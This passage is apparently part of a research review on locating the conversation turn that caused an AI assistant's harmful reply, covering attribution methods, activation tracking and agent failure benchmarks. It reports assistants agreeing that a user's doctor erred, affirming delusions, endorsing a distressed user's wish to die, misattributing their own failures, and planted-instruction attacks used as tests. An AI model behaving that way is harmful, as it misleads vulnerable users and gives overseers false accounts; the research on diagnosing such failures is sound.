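Leaving out passages one at a time takes one model pass per passage, and estimating Shapley values by sampling takes many more. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of passes by searching in groups. To find the five most influential passages among 200, it divides them into eight groups of 25 and scores each group with Shapley values and other measures. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats. After six rounds, five single passages remain.

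AttnTrace compares the two methods with older ones on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. One test put an instruction to give a wrong answer at five places in documents averaging about 11,000 words. Another added five false passages to a searchable collection, from which the system retrieved 50 passages per question. Each method had to pick five passages. Precision is the share of those picks that were planted, and times are in seconds per reply.

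| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Seconds | Precision, false passages | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Model cites its own sources | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
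| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Leave-one-out did so badly because the planted texts were redundant, and deleting one left the other four in place. The opposite method, which gives the model one passage at a time, matched TracLLM on the planted instructions in about a hundredth of the time, because each copy was enough by itself. But this method would miss causes that work only together. When two planted texts were both needed, TracLLM and AttnTrace each found 98% of the planted instructions, in 389 and 21 seconds respectively.

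The methods probably work less well on conversations than they did in these tests. The planted texts were out of place in the documents and strong enough to determine the answer, and nothing in the medicine conversation stands out like that.

Most of these methods also need access to the model's probabilities or internal weights, which companies rarely give to outsiders. AttnTrace can use an open model as a stand-in. Llama-3.1-8B read contexts that had misled GPT-5, along with GPT-5's replies, and picked five passages from each context. Deleting those passages cut the rate of misled replies from 60% to zero. A stand-in works well here because almost any model can recognise the influence of an explicit instruction. It would be less reliable for an assistant that gradually came to agree with a user, because another model might not share that tendency.

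### What a low score can hide

A turn can influence a conversation and still get a low score, for instance when the model already knows what the turn says. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared attribution rankings before and after training a model on some of the passages. A passage that supports the answer should rank about the same both times. For Llama 3 8B, four methods, including ContextCite and TracLLM, gave overlaps of only 0.36 to 0.43 between the two rankings, where 1 means identical. If an early reply says that blood pressure tablets can cause tiredness, deleting that reply may change nothing, because the model learned the fact in training. A claim that this user's doctor made a mistake is new to the model, so its score is less affected by this problem.

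A more fundamental problem is that deleting a reply doesn't remove its effects on later turns. When the model writes reply 10, the context already includes message 9, which reports a cancelled appointment, and message 10, which asks for a schedule. Both remain if reply 5 is deleted, so the schedule is still the obvious next step and reply 5 scores close to zero. But in the resampling example, reply 5 raised the probability of harm by 0.40, more than any other turn before the harmful reply.

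The two results are compatible because attribution holds every later turn fixed, so it measures only the direct influence of reply 5 on the last reply, not its influence through the turns in between. An investigator who ranks turns by their attribution to the harmful reply will tend to find the turns that passed the problem on and can miss the turn that started it.

In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) measured how often this happens and named it "provenance collapse". In one of their examples, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim rests on the customer's health reason and an insurance record, which the assistant had combined a few turns earlier. Ordinary attribution gave its highest score to a booking cancellation notice that contains nothing about insurance.

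The Tokengeist method applies attribution repeatedly. It finds up to three earlier turns that best explain the claim. If one of them is an assistant turn, Tokengeist then searches the text before it for what best explains that turn. It traces a software tool's result to the assistant's request for it. The search stops at messages from the user or the developer, or after eight steps.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,592 passages from 622 conversations with tool-using assistants. With plain average attention, a single search found between 11% and 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and dataset. Repeated searching raised that to between 82% and 94%, but increased the time per passage from about 0.2 seconds to between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds.

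Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked only samples, so the percentages measure agreement with the annotations, not with what happened inside the model. The longest chains also ran almost entirely through tool calls. Even with a simple measure of text similarity in place of attention, repeated searching raised the share of sources found from 40% to 77% on one dataset. This suggests that the method often follows a piece of information, such as a booking number, as it is copied from turn to turn, but a growing distrust of doctors isn't copied that way.

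Stopping at user messages also means that, in the medicine conversation, the search could end at message 9 without tracing what led to the decision to cancel the appointment. Tokengeist explains where the assistant got its material, but it can't show that the assistant had already changed the user's mind.

### Testing a model's account of its own failure

If asked which earlier messages caused its mistake, the assistant would reread the transcript and generate a new explanation, not retrieve a record of how it produced the original reply. Asking is easier than measuring influence, but the answer calls for caution, partly because models that cited their own sources had poor precision in the AttnTrace comparison.

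Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) tested such accounts directly in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*. Their dataset, MTAG-Bench, contains 4,167 mostly synthetic conversations. The main part pairs 1,217 harmless conversations with 1,217 in which an assistant went along with an unsafe request. These conversations average about 18 turns each. Another 1,146 are used only to train a detector of unsafe conversations, and the remaining 587 are harmless but look suspicious.

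To produce the labels, the researchers replaced parts of each unsafe conversation with neutral text and replayed it. They tested user turns near the first unsafe reply, earlier turns that might have contributed, and phrases within those turns. A judge model scored how unsafe the outcome was from 0 to 1. A drop in the score of at least 0.40 counted as strong evidence against the replaced text, and a drop of 0.25 to 0.40 as weak evidence. The researchers discarded any trial in which an unedited replay failed to reproduce the original exactly.

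The threshold of 0.40 is a convention, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that the edit made the conversation safe. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 meets the threshold, but in part of the dataset a reply that scores 0.55 still counts as unsafe if the judge's confidence is high enough.

Only 632 of the 1,217 unsafe conversations contained a phrase that strong evidence linked to the unsafe outcome. Causes spread over several turns could explain some of the others, but many may not have been failures. Two people read the 182 unsafe conversations reserved for testing and agreed on the outcome in 90.7% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.78), but both judged it at least partly unsafe in only 117. They confirmed 84.2% of the conversations with strong evidence and 41.9% of those that only a judge model had labelled unsafe.

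Subramanian and colleagues trained MTAG-Probe, a text classifier with about 400 million parameters, on these labels. It reads a finished conversation and scores each user turn and each word, without access to the assistant's model. In effect, it predicts what a replay would find. The researchers also asked the model that had failed and a separate safety judge to identify the responsible user turns, and compared their answers with the classifier's.

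| Method | Turn F1 | Top-ranked turn correct | False attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 63.6 | 85.0% | 28.7% |
| The failed model's own account | 35.6 | 59.0% | 99.3% |
| Safety judge | 39.5 | 83.0% | 94.7% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. Of the turns MTAG-Probe flagged, 56.2% had evidence against them (precision), and it flagged 73.3% of all turns with such evidence (recall). False attribution is the share of conversations with no such turns in which a method still flagged one. The comparison covers 250 conversations, 100 with evidence and 150 without. It excludes those where either model gave an unusable answer, which happened 15% of the time with the failed models and 27% with the judges.

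The safety judge picked the right turn first almost as often as MTAG-Probe did, but it nearly always flagged something, even when nothing was wrong. The failed models did this too, and they picked the right turn less often. On the 587 harmless but suspicious-looking conversations, they flagged a user turn 93.9% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the judges and 42.2% for MTAG-Probe. A simple list of risky words did slightly better than MTAG-Probe, at 37.1%.

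A model's confident explanation of its own failure is therefore weak evidence, since the model would probably have given one for a harmless conversation too. The test used two small, fairly old models (Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B), and newer ones may make this mistake less often. Asking them the same question about harmless conversations would show whether they do.

### Whether removing the flagged text prevents the failure

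MTAG-Probe's highlights agreed well with the choices of two human readers, who had marked the essential user turns before seeing the highlights. In 116 of the 117 conversations that both readers judged unsafe, the highlights included at least one turn from each reader's list. Another method, which masks one user turn at a time and ranks the turns by how much this lowers the classifier's estimate of danger, found a turn from each list in 83.

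Gradient methods also did worse. On a smaller set of conversations, MTAG-Probe ranked a correct turn first 83.5% of the time, compared with 71.6% for gradient × input and 49.5% for integrated gradients. Subramanian and colleagues suggest this is because gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, while the study's labels come from replacing whole pieces of text.

For a stronger test, the researchers deleted the 15% of the user's words that MTAG-Probe scored highest and regenerated every assistant reply from that point on. They first replayed the 182 unsafe conversations without the deletion to see which failures recurred. One judge model rated the final reply unsafe in 99 of these replays, and another in 51. Among the cases where the failure recurred, deleting the flagged words made 84.3% of final replies safe according to either judge.

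Deleting the same number of words at random made 49.5% safe according to the first judge and 43.1% according to the second. Much of the 84.3% therefore comes from damaging the user's messages at all, and choosing which words to delete added 35 to 41 percentage points. Some failures also reappeared in other replies, so the success rate fell to 55.8% and 70.4% when the later replies had to be safe as well as the final one. The gap between 99 and 51 also matters, because if the two judges disagree about whether a conversation failed, their judgments can hardly establish what caused the failure.

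The scores were also sensitive to wording. When the researchers paraphrased the user's messages without changing their meaning, MTAG-Probe's turn F1 fell from 61.9 to 46.9. (The starting figure differs from 63.6 because this test covered more conversations.) Paraphrasing mainly affected which turns it flagged, and its ability to find the right words within a turn hardly changed. Two users who asked for the same thing in different words could therefore get different explanations of what went wrong.

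### When only one speaker can be at fault

MTAG-Probe uses the assistant's replies as context but can flag only user turns. In the medicine conversation, it could flag message 5, where the user asks whether the doctor has made a mistake, but not reply 5, where the assistant says the doctor probably has.

The training labels also tend to overstate the influence of the user's turn. When an investigator replaces message 5 with a neutral question, the assistant answers that question, so the original reply 5 disappears as well. In the resampling example, message 5 raised the probability of harm by 0.05 and reply 5 raised it by a further 0.40. Replacing the message would undo both increases, and the fall of about 0.45 would count as strong evidence against the user's turn, although most of it came from removing the assistant's reply.

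Subramanian and colleagues made this choice to find what users contribute when safeguards fail, and they acknowledge that it excludes failures to which the assistant's earlier replies contributed. This is reasonable for deliberate misuse, where a developer needs to know which message got past the safeguards. But if the user is the one harmed, the same method would assign the cause to the victim before anyone had examined the evidence.

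The excluded cases may be common. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer and used GPT-4o to classify the causes. GPT-4o attributed more than 70 to 90% of the errors to the model's own earlier replies in the conversation. These classifications come from a single model and cover tasks with checkable answers, and the proportion could be quite different when a conversation ends in dangerous advice.

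Turn Surgery has the opposite restriction. It replaces only the assistant's replies, so it can trace a failure only to the assistant. In the medicine conversation, Turn Surgery might select reply 5 and MTAG-Probe might select message 5, and each result would look like a finding about who was responsible. To compare the two speakers, an investigator has to test both in the same way, first replacing message 5 while keeping reply 5 as recorded, then replacing reply 5 while keeping message 5.

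## Following drift through the model's internal state

Most of the methods described so far work with the text of a conversation or the probability of a reply. An investigator who has the model itself can also examine the numbers it computes as it reads the conversation, and look for the turn at which they start to change. In principle, this could reveal drift before it shows in the wording of a reply.

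### Activations, directions and features

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an *activation*, a list of several thousand numbers that encodes what the model has computed so far about that token and the text before it. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many traits correspond roughly to a *direction* in that space. To find a trait's direction, researchers average the activations from replies that show the trait, do the same for replies that don't, and subtract one average from the other.

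To chart a conversation, the investigator averages the activations over all the tokens of a reply and measures how far the result lies along the direction, which is called its projection:

pₜ = v · āₜ

Here āₜ is the average activation in reply t, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. Suppose v separates cautious medical advice from uncritical agreement. In the medicine conversation, the line might stay high for replies 1 and 2, fall at reply 3 and stay low. Making the chart doesn't require resampling, only running the model again on the full context, including anything the transcript leaves out.

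A direction measures only a trait that someone chose in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long list of learned directions, called *features*. Researchers, or more often a language model, then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. Because the features are learned before they are labeled, an investigator can use them to find something they did not think to look for.

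### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a project involving Anthropic, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues built an axis, a direction in a model's activations, that measures how close the model is to its usual persona. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost. The models also answered as themselves. For each model, the axis is the average activation for its ordinary replies minus the average for the characters it fully adopted.

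The researchers then charted simulated conversations of up to 15 exchanges, 100 on each of four subjects, and repeated this with three different language models as the user. All three tested models stayed near their usual persona while helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three simulated users.

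Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature tended to precede replies far from its usual persona, while practical questions tended to precede replies close to it. Lu and colleagues measured this by converting each user message into numbers representing its meaning and fitting a linear model. The messages explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply.

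Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. But messages about grief look very different from messages about code, so much of the 53 to 77% may reflect the subject of the conversation. An investigator usually has one conversation on one subject and wants to know why the line fell at a particular reply, and the message alone did little to predict the drop. To find out, the investigator can send the same message at the start of a new conversation. If the reply lands just as low, the message is enough to explain its position, but if it lands much higher, the earlier conversation contributed.

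In another test, the researchers had the models play a role in the first exchange and sent a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the usual persona, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from that persona, and the demon complied more often. Distance isn't itself harmful, so a low point on the chart is a reason to read that part of the transcript closely, but it doesn't identify a fault.

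To test whether the internal state affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which stops the projection from falling below a set minimum τ:

h ← h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one token. If its projection is 2 and the minimum is 5, the min term is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is above 5, nothing changes. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The harmful replies came from prompts that told the model to adopt a bad character, so this figure doesn't measure how well capping prevents gradual drift.

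In one case study, Qwen assured a user with growing delusions about AI sentience that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues replayed both conversations with the same user messages but with capping switched on. This time, Qwen gave measured answers, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress.

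These are single conversations, so an investigator would want placebo replays to rule out chance. The researchers also applied capping to every token from the start, so the replays suggest that the internal state contributed to the harm but don't show when it began to. Switching capping on from reply 3, then from reply 4, and so on would help narrow that down, much like handing over to a more cautious model partway through.

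The three models are fairly small by current standards, and none of them reasoned before answering in these tests (the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode). *ContextEcho* (2026) measures the behaviour, but not the activations, of 23 leading models from ten organisations. It reports drift in some models during very long coding sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long. The stability that Lu and colleagues saw in coding may therefore hold only for short conversations. Inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the models' usual manner, so at least this kind of drift is easy to reverse.

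### When a direction changes its meaning

Charting a direction over a conversation assumes that it means the same thing at the end as at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to find a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They then gave the model a ready-made conversation in which an assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

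After this conversation, the model still represented true answers to general science questions as factual and false ones as nonfactual, but for questions about chakras this had reversed. The share of chakra questions it answered correctly also fell from 77.8% to zero. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adapting to the role the conversation gave it, since a science-fiction story presented as fiction had much less effect.

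In the medicine conversation, a chart of factuality might therefore show nothing wrong at reply 7. By then the transcript has treated the doctor's mistake as fact for several exchanges, and the claim that an unsuitable medicine is causing the pounding heart is consistent with that. Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change behaviour, can also vary in its effect. In some cases, adding the same direction had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

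Lampinen and colleagues did not test the Assistant Axis, which may be more stable. An investigator can check any direction by copying the conversation at several points, adding the same test questions with known answers to each copy, and seeing whether the direction still separates them. Some of the questions should be about the subject of the conversation, because those were the ones that swapped in Lampinen and colleagues' study.

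### Is drift gradual or sudden?

It matters to an investigator whether drift usually builds slowly or happens all at once, because gradual harm may have no decisive turn. Published studies seem to disagree about which is more common, but they measure different things.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift is bounded. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token, qₜ, differed from those of a reference model, pₜ, that had read the same conversation:

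Dₜ = D_KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

GPT-4.1 was the reference for measuring divergence. In one test, small open models rewrote a passage over eight exchanges under fixed rules, including a formal tone, while the user pushed for a more casual one. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated around a level instead of growing without limit. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered their average divergence by 6 to 12%.

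To estimate the level at which divergence settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

The change is zero when the level is −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so that level is 20.4. Reminders lowered it to 17.6, but for Llama 3.1 70B the estimated level rose with them, from 14.8 to 15.7.

The researchers take a negative slope b as evidence of a force that pulls the model back. But a slope of −1 means that the next value doesn't depend on the current one, and three of their six slopes are within 0.05 of −1. Random scatter around a fixed level would also produce slopes near −1. Another slope was −2.44, which, taken literally, would mean that every deviation leads to a larger one in the opposite direction. Runs this short can show that divergence did not grow out of control, but they provide little evidence about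 why.

Divergence from a reference model can also miss harm. If GPT-4.1 had gone along with the user's distrust of the doctor as readily as the tested model did, divergence would have stayed low while both models gave bad advice.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, instead studied how long a model keeps to a correct answer under pressure. They took questions that nine models had first answered correctly, sent up to eight follow-ups that challenged the answer, and recorded the round T at which the model first got it wrong. The data cover 36,951 turns. They used survival analysis, a set of methods developed for questions such as how long patients live after treatment. Its central quantity is the *hazard*, the chance of failing at round t after surviving until then:

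h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The chance of getting through t rounds is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)). With a constant hazard of 0.1, for example, 43% of conversations would get through all eight rounds.

A large jump in meaning between consecutive user messages was associated with a much higher hazard (an estimated 4.7 times as high for GPT-4o), while a large total of such changes since the start of the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. Li, Krishnan and Padman infer that abrupt shifts are dangerous and that models adapt to slow ones. Neither inference is settled, and the second is especially doubtful.

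Longer conversations have more time to accumulate changes, so a large total may result from survival rather than cause it. The paper also reports that conversations in the top quarter for total change failed after a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk ones, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect. The follow-ups came from fixed templates, so the size of a jump partly reflects which challenge the user sent next. A first wrong answer happens at a single round by definition, so its timing can't show whether the tendency to give it had been building up.

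An exploratory experiment examined the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B during 26 long dialogues. Fourteen tested an instruction never to use contractions, and the other 12 tested a safety instruction. The model eventually broke its instruction in 21 dialogues, and in 20 of those the change looked sharp, most often near turn 10. But the experiment recorded activations only at every fifth turn, so a change spread over four turns could look like a jump. It also measured them along directions defined by the difference between obeying and disobeying, so the measurements would be expected to change when the behaviour did. The model broke its instruction in all 12 safety dialogues, which left no successful ones for comparison.

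A steady build-up can also produce a change that looks sudden. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B followed an S-shaped curve as the context filled with more examples of a pattern. Suppose each exchange adds 1 to the log-odds of a harmful reply, starting from −5. The probability is about 1% at the start, 5% after two exchanges and 12% after three. It then climbs to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% over the next four. Someone reading the replies would see a sudden collapse around the fifth exchange, although every exchange added the same amount to the log-odds.

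The pattern may also depend on the model. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to theatrical, in-character replies. One feature was active in 4.3% of ordinary assistant samples but in 23% of samples where the user expressed stress. In a multi-turn test with emotional messages, Gemma switched into this mode immediately, while Llama drifted into it over several turns. An investigator therefore can't assume either pattern and has to chart the internal state of the model involved in the incident at every reply.

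### Features averaged over a turn

An ordinary sparse autoencoder produces a separate set of features for every token, which is far too much to inspect in a long conversation. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations over a turn before they extract any features:

x̄ = (1/|T|) Σₜ xₜ

Here |T| is the number of tokens in the turn and xₜ is the activation at token t. The autoencoder then represents the whole turn with about 128 of its 32,768 features. Averaging removes details that vary from word to word and keeps what is common across the turn, such as its subject or tone.

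In one example, an assistant says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the answer is 88. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, while the ordinary features captured only digits and numerical reasoning. A judge model comparing descriptions of the same turn preferred the turn-averaged features 87.9% of the time. But they were less accurate for picking a particular turn out of ten candidates, at 73.9% compared with 95.0% for the best ordinary features. Averaging could therefore hide one damaging sentence in a long, otherwise sensible reply.

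Der and colleagues next link the features into an *attribution graph*, in which each node is a feature and each link estimates how much one feature affected another. The weight of a link from feature A to feature B is

W = α_A × (1/|T_A|) Σₜ (d_A · gₜ)

α_A is the strength of feature A, d_A is its direction, and |T_A| is the number of tokens in its turn. The gradient gₜ measures how quickly feature B would change if the activation at token t changed slightly. Unlike the gradient scores described earlier, which run from the input text to the reply, these links connect intermediate steps inside the model.

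The number of nodes is roughly turns × layers × features per turn, instead of tokens × layers × features per token. A conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens in total, four layers and 128 features would have about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000. The number of nodes falls by a factor equal to the average number of tokens per turn, so the reduction would be much greater with replies of several hundred tokens.

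The researchers applied this to a 14-turn conversation from a collection of real chat logs, in which the assistant first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. They built the graph from the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B as it read the transcript. Another model had written the replies, so the graph shows how Qwen processed them, not necessarily how they were produced. Automatic pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million links to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 links. The researchers traced the nonsense back to a feature for repetitive text, then to one for attempts to override safety rules, and then to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With ordinary features, the same search led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which do not explain the nonsense.

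This is a plausible account of the failure, but the researchers assembled the final graph by hand. They chose which strong links to follow and which features to group together, and a language model had written the labels. With 110,000 links to choose from, someone else might have produced a different but equally plausible account. Asking several people to trace the same graph independently would show how much the account depends on those choices.

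Der and colleagues tested the links by intervention on 300 other conversations of two, four or six turns. For each of the 40 strongest links between layers in each graph, they nudged the source feature throughout its turn and measured the change in the target feature. The direction of the change matched the prediction almost every time. Its size matched less well, and the correlation between predicted and measured effects weakened as conversations got longer, probably because a gradient describes only small, direct effects and long conversations have more indirect ones.

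The 14-turn conversation is more than twice as long as any in these checks. The checks also measured changes in other features, not in what the model wrote. To confirm the explanation for the nonsense, an investigator would need to suppress the feature for override attempts and see whether the nonsense became less likely.

### Why activation patching fails after two runs diverge

*Activation patching* is the internal counterpart of replacing a turn. The investigator runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run to the same place in the other, and sees whether the output changes. It works best when the inputs differ in one detail. For example, one prompt asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in and the other asks the same about the Colosseum. If copying one activation changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carries the information the model used.

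Token positions in two versions of the medicine conversation stop lining up once reply 5 differs, because the two replies have different lengths and every later reply depends on them. The 900th token might belong to a warning in one run and to advice about diet in the other, so an activation from one run has no matching position in the other. Li and colleagues partly avoided this in Turn Surgery by patching at the recorded user messages, which contain the same words in both runs. This doesn't work if a simulated user writes new messages.

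Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, encountered this problem with an agent that used live websites. At each step, Qwen 2.5 7B received a list of the page's available actions and had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it invented an action that wasn't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

To create matched pairs, the researchers took steps where the agent had chosen a valid action and removed that action from the list. The agent invented an action in only 38% of these cases. After a single step, the two runs were on different pages with different histories, so they were no longer comparable.

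Aghzal and colleagues also tried patching within a single step. They scrambled the model's representation of different parts of the prompt and then restored one activation at a time. Restoring an activation recovered up to 0.36 of the probability of the original output when they had scrambled the action list, but less than 0.02 when they had scrambled the task description. So the list mattered, but they could not identify what in it caused the invention. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value and could recover it from its history when the list was scrambled, so there were again redundant causes, here within one prompt.

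Simpler measurements did better at prediction. A *probe*, a linear classifier trained on activations, could often predict that the agent would invent an action before the agent had written a token. Given one invented and one valid action, the probe rated the invented one riskier about 80% of the time. Pushing activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the inventions and spoiled 7% of the valid actions, but much of the effect disappeared after a small change to the format of the list. A similar probe might show that a harmful reply was already likely when the user's message arrived, but not which earlier turn had made it likely.

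### Access to the model

These methods require different kinds of access.

| Method | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Survival analysis | Many transcripts with scored answers |
| Divergence from a reference model | Token probabilities from both models |
| Charting a direction or using a probe | Activations for the conversation, and labelled examples to find the direction |
| Capping, steering or patching | The ability to change activations while the model runs |
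| Turn-averaged features and graphs | Activations from a large set of training conversations, and gradients |

Everything in the last three rows effectively requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but they must match the version used in the conversation. For a closed model, only the company and those it grants access can do this work, so a user's lawyer or an outside researcher would need the company's cooperation.

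An outsider could instead run the transcript through an open model and chart that model's activations, but the chart could be misleading. Lampinen and colleagues found that their model's internal state changed dramatically as it processed a conversation it had not written. A stand-in model could therefore show convincing drift even if it would never have produced the harmful replies itself.

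## Checking whether the right turn was found

A method for locating faults will usually name a turn whether or not it has found the right one. In MTAG-Bench, for example, models often attributed fault to a user turn in harmless conversations. Researchers check such answers in one of two ways. They can compare the named turn with a label, which is the turn people decided in advance was decisive. Or they can change the named turn, let the run continue, and see whether the outcome improves.

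The best-developed tests of both kinds use software agents, which are easier to check than conversations with a person. A program can decide whether an agent completed its task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) uses airline and shop tasks in which another language model plays the customer and success depends only on the final state of a database. An investigator can restore a database to its state before any step, which isn't possible with a person. The agent's task also stays fixed, whereas what the user wanted in the medicine conversation changed.

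Even the choice of simulated customer can change a method's score. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced one simulated customer with another, the score of a text-based detector of failed runs fell from 0.81 to 0.55, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Scores from agent tests are therefore only a rough guide to how well a method would work on a conversation with a real user.

### Agreement with a labelled step

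*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this problem. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together to answer a question. Automatically assembled teams produced 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130 steps.

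A step counts as a *decisive error* if correcting it would have turned failure into success:

Δₜ = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0, and otherwise Δₜ = 0

Here τ is the recorded run, τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same run with step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest gets the label. In one run, the agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent fetched a table at step 12. Another overlooked the tenth-place film at step 16, which is the labeled step, and the answer given at step 19 was five instead of six.

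Three experts read the logs and judged what a correction would have done, but nobody ran the corrected versions. The experts' work took about 84 hours. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. A run may contain poor steps besides the labelled one, as *CatchBench* (2026) points out, and a judge model that picks one of those gets no credit.

The researchers had GPT-4o look for the decisive step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it saw a mistake, and bisecting the log. Reading the whole log identified the responsible agent most accurately, at 53.5%. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but it scored only 14.2%, compared with 11.6% for random guesses averaged the same way. All three methods' scores fell to nearly zero on the longest logs.

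Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map which steps used information from earlier ones and trace errors through the map. With GLM-5.2, this found the exact step in 52.7% of the 184 runs. The same model found it in 17.9% when it simply read the whole log, so most of the gain came from the procedure.

### The last-step shortcut

A method can match the labels without analyzing the run if the labels tend to mark the same position. Naagarajan and Streif built a set of failed runs from the airline and shop tasks and tested a rule that always picks the last step. On three parts of the set, the rule matched the label in 67%, 88% and 96% of failures. A GPT-4o judge that read the runs matched the label less often on all three.

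The rule did well because of how the researchers assigned the labels. They looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Most failed agents never made such a change. They gave up while the goal was still achievable, so the researchers labeled the point where they gave up, which is nearly always at the end. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) had a decisive step that replay could verify. On 38 failures with a verified step, the best fixed-position rule scored 44%, compared with 42.5% for random guessing.

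The range of 67 to 96% applies only to those three parts of Naagarajan and Streif's own set, although *ReplayRCA* cites it as a finding about existing benchmarks. On Who&When, always naming the last step is right for 12% of the Magentic-One runs, and always naming the first step is right for 16% of the other runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the score of the best fixed-position rule from a method's accuracy. Six of ten published results on Who&When still show a clear gain after this correction. The original study's best result on the Magentic-One runs is 8.6%, below the 12% from always naming the last step.

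The same problem could arise with harmful conversations. If annotators label the first visible failure, many labels will fall near the end, and always choosing the last reply will look accurate. In the medicine conversation, this would select reply 10, which the investigator already knew about.

One way to get more trustworthy labels is to plant the errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes how a later benchmark, Who&When Pro, was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. This establishes the cause by experiment, but planted errors can be easy to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step's written reasoning without comparing it with other steps. It found the planted error in 95% of runs from one agent system and 100% from another.

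In the second system, the written reasoning also stopped at the planted error. Judge models trained on those labels scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. On another benchmark, which mixes planted and natural errors, a similar classifier scored 65.7% on the planted errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% on the natural ones, where GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%.

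This may help explain why Deng and colleagues' method reached 80.3% on a sample from Who&When Pro. GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% on the same sample just by reading the whole log, about four times its score on Who&When. Results on natural errors are a better guide to how a method will do on a real incident.

### Separating a cause from its consequences

A late step can look wrong only because it builds on an earlier mistake. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for a judge model to distinguish such steps from the original mistake. The model first works out how the task should have gone. For this, it is given the task, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between, because a coherent run can seem convincing even when it is mistaken.

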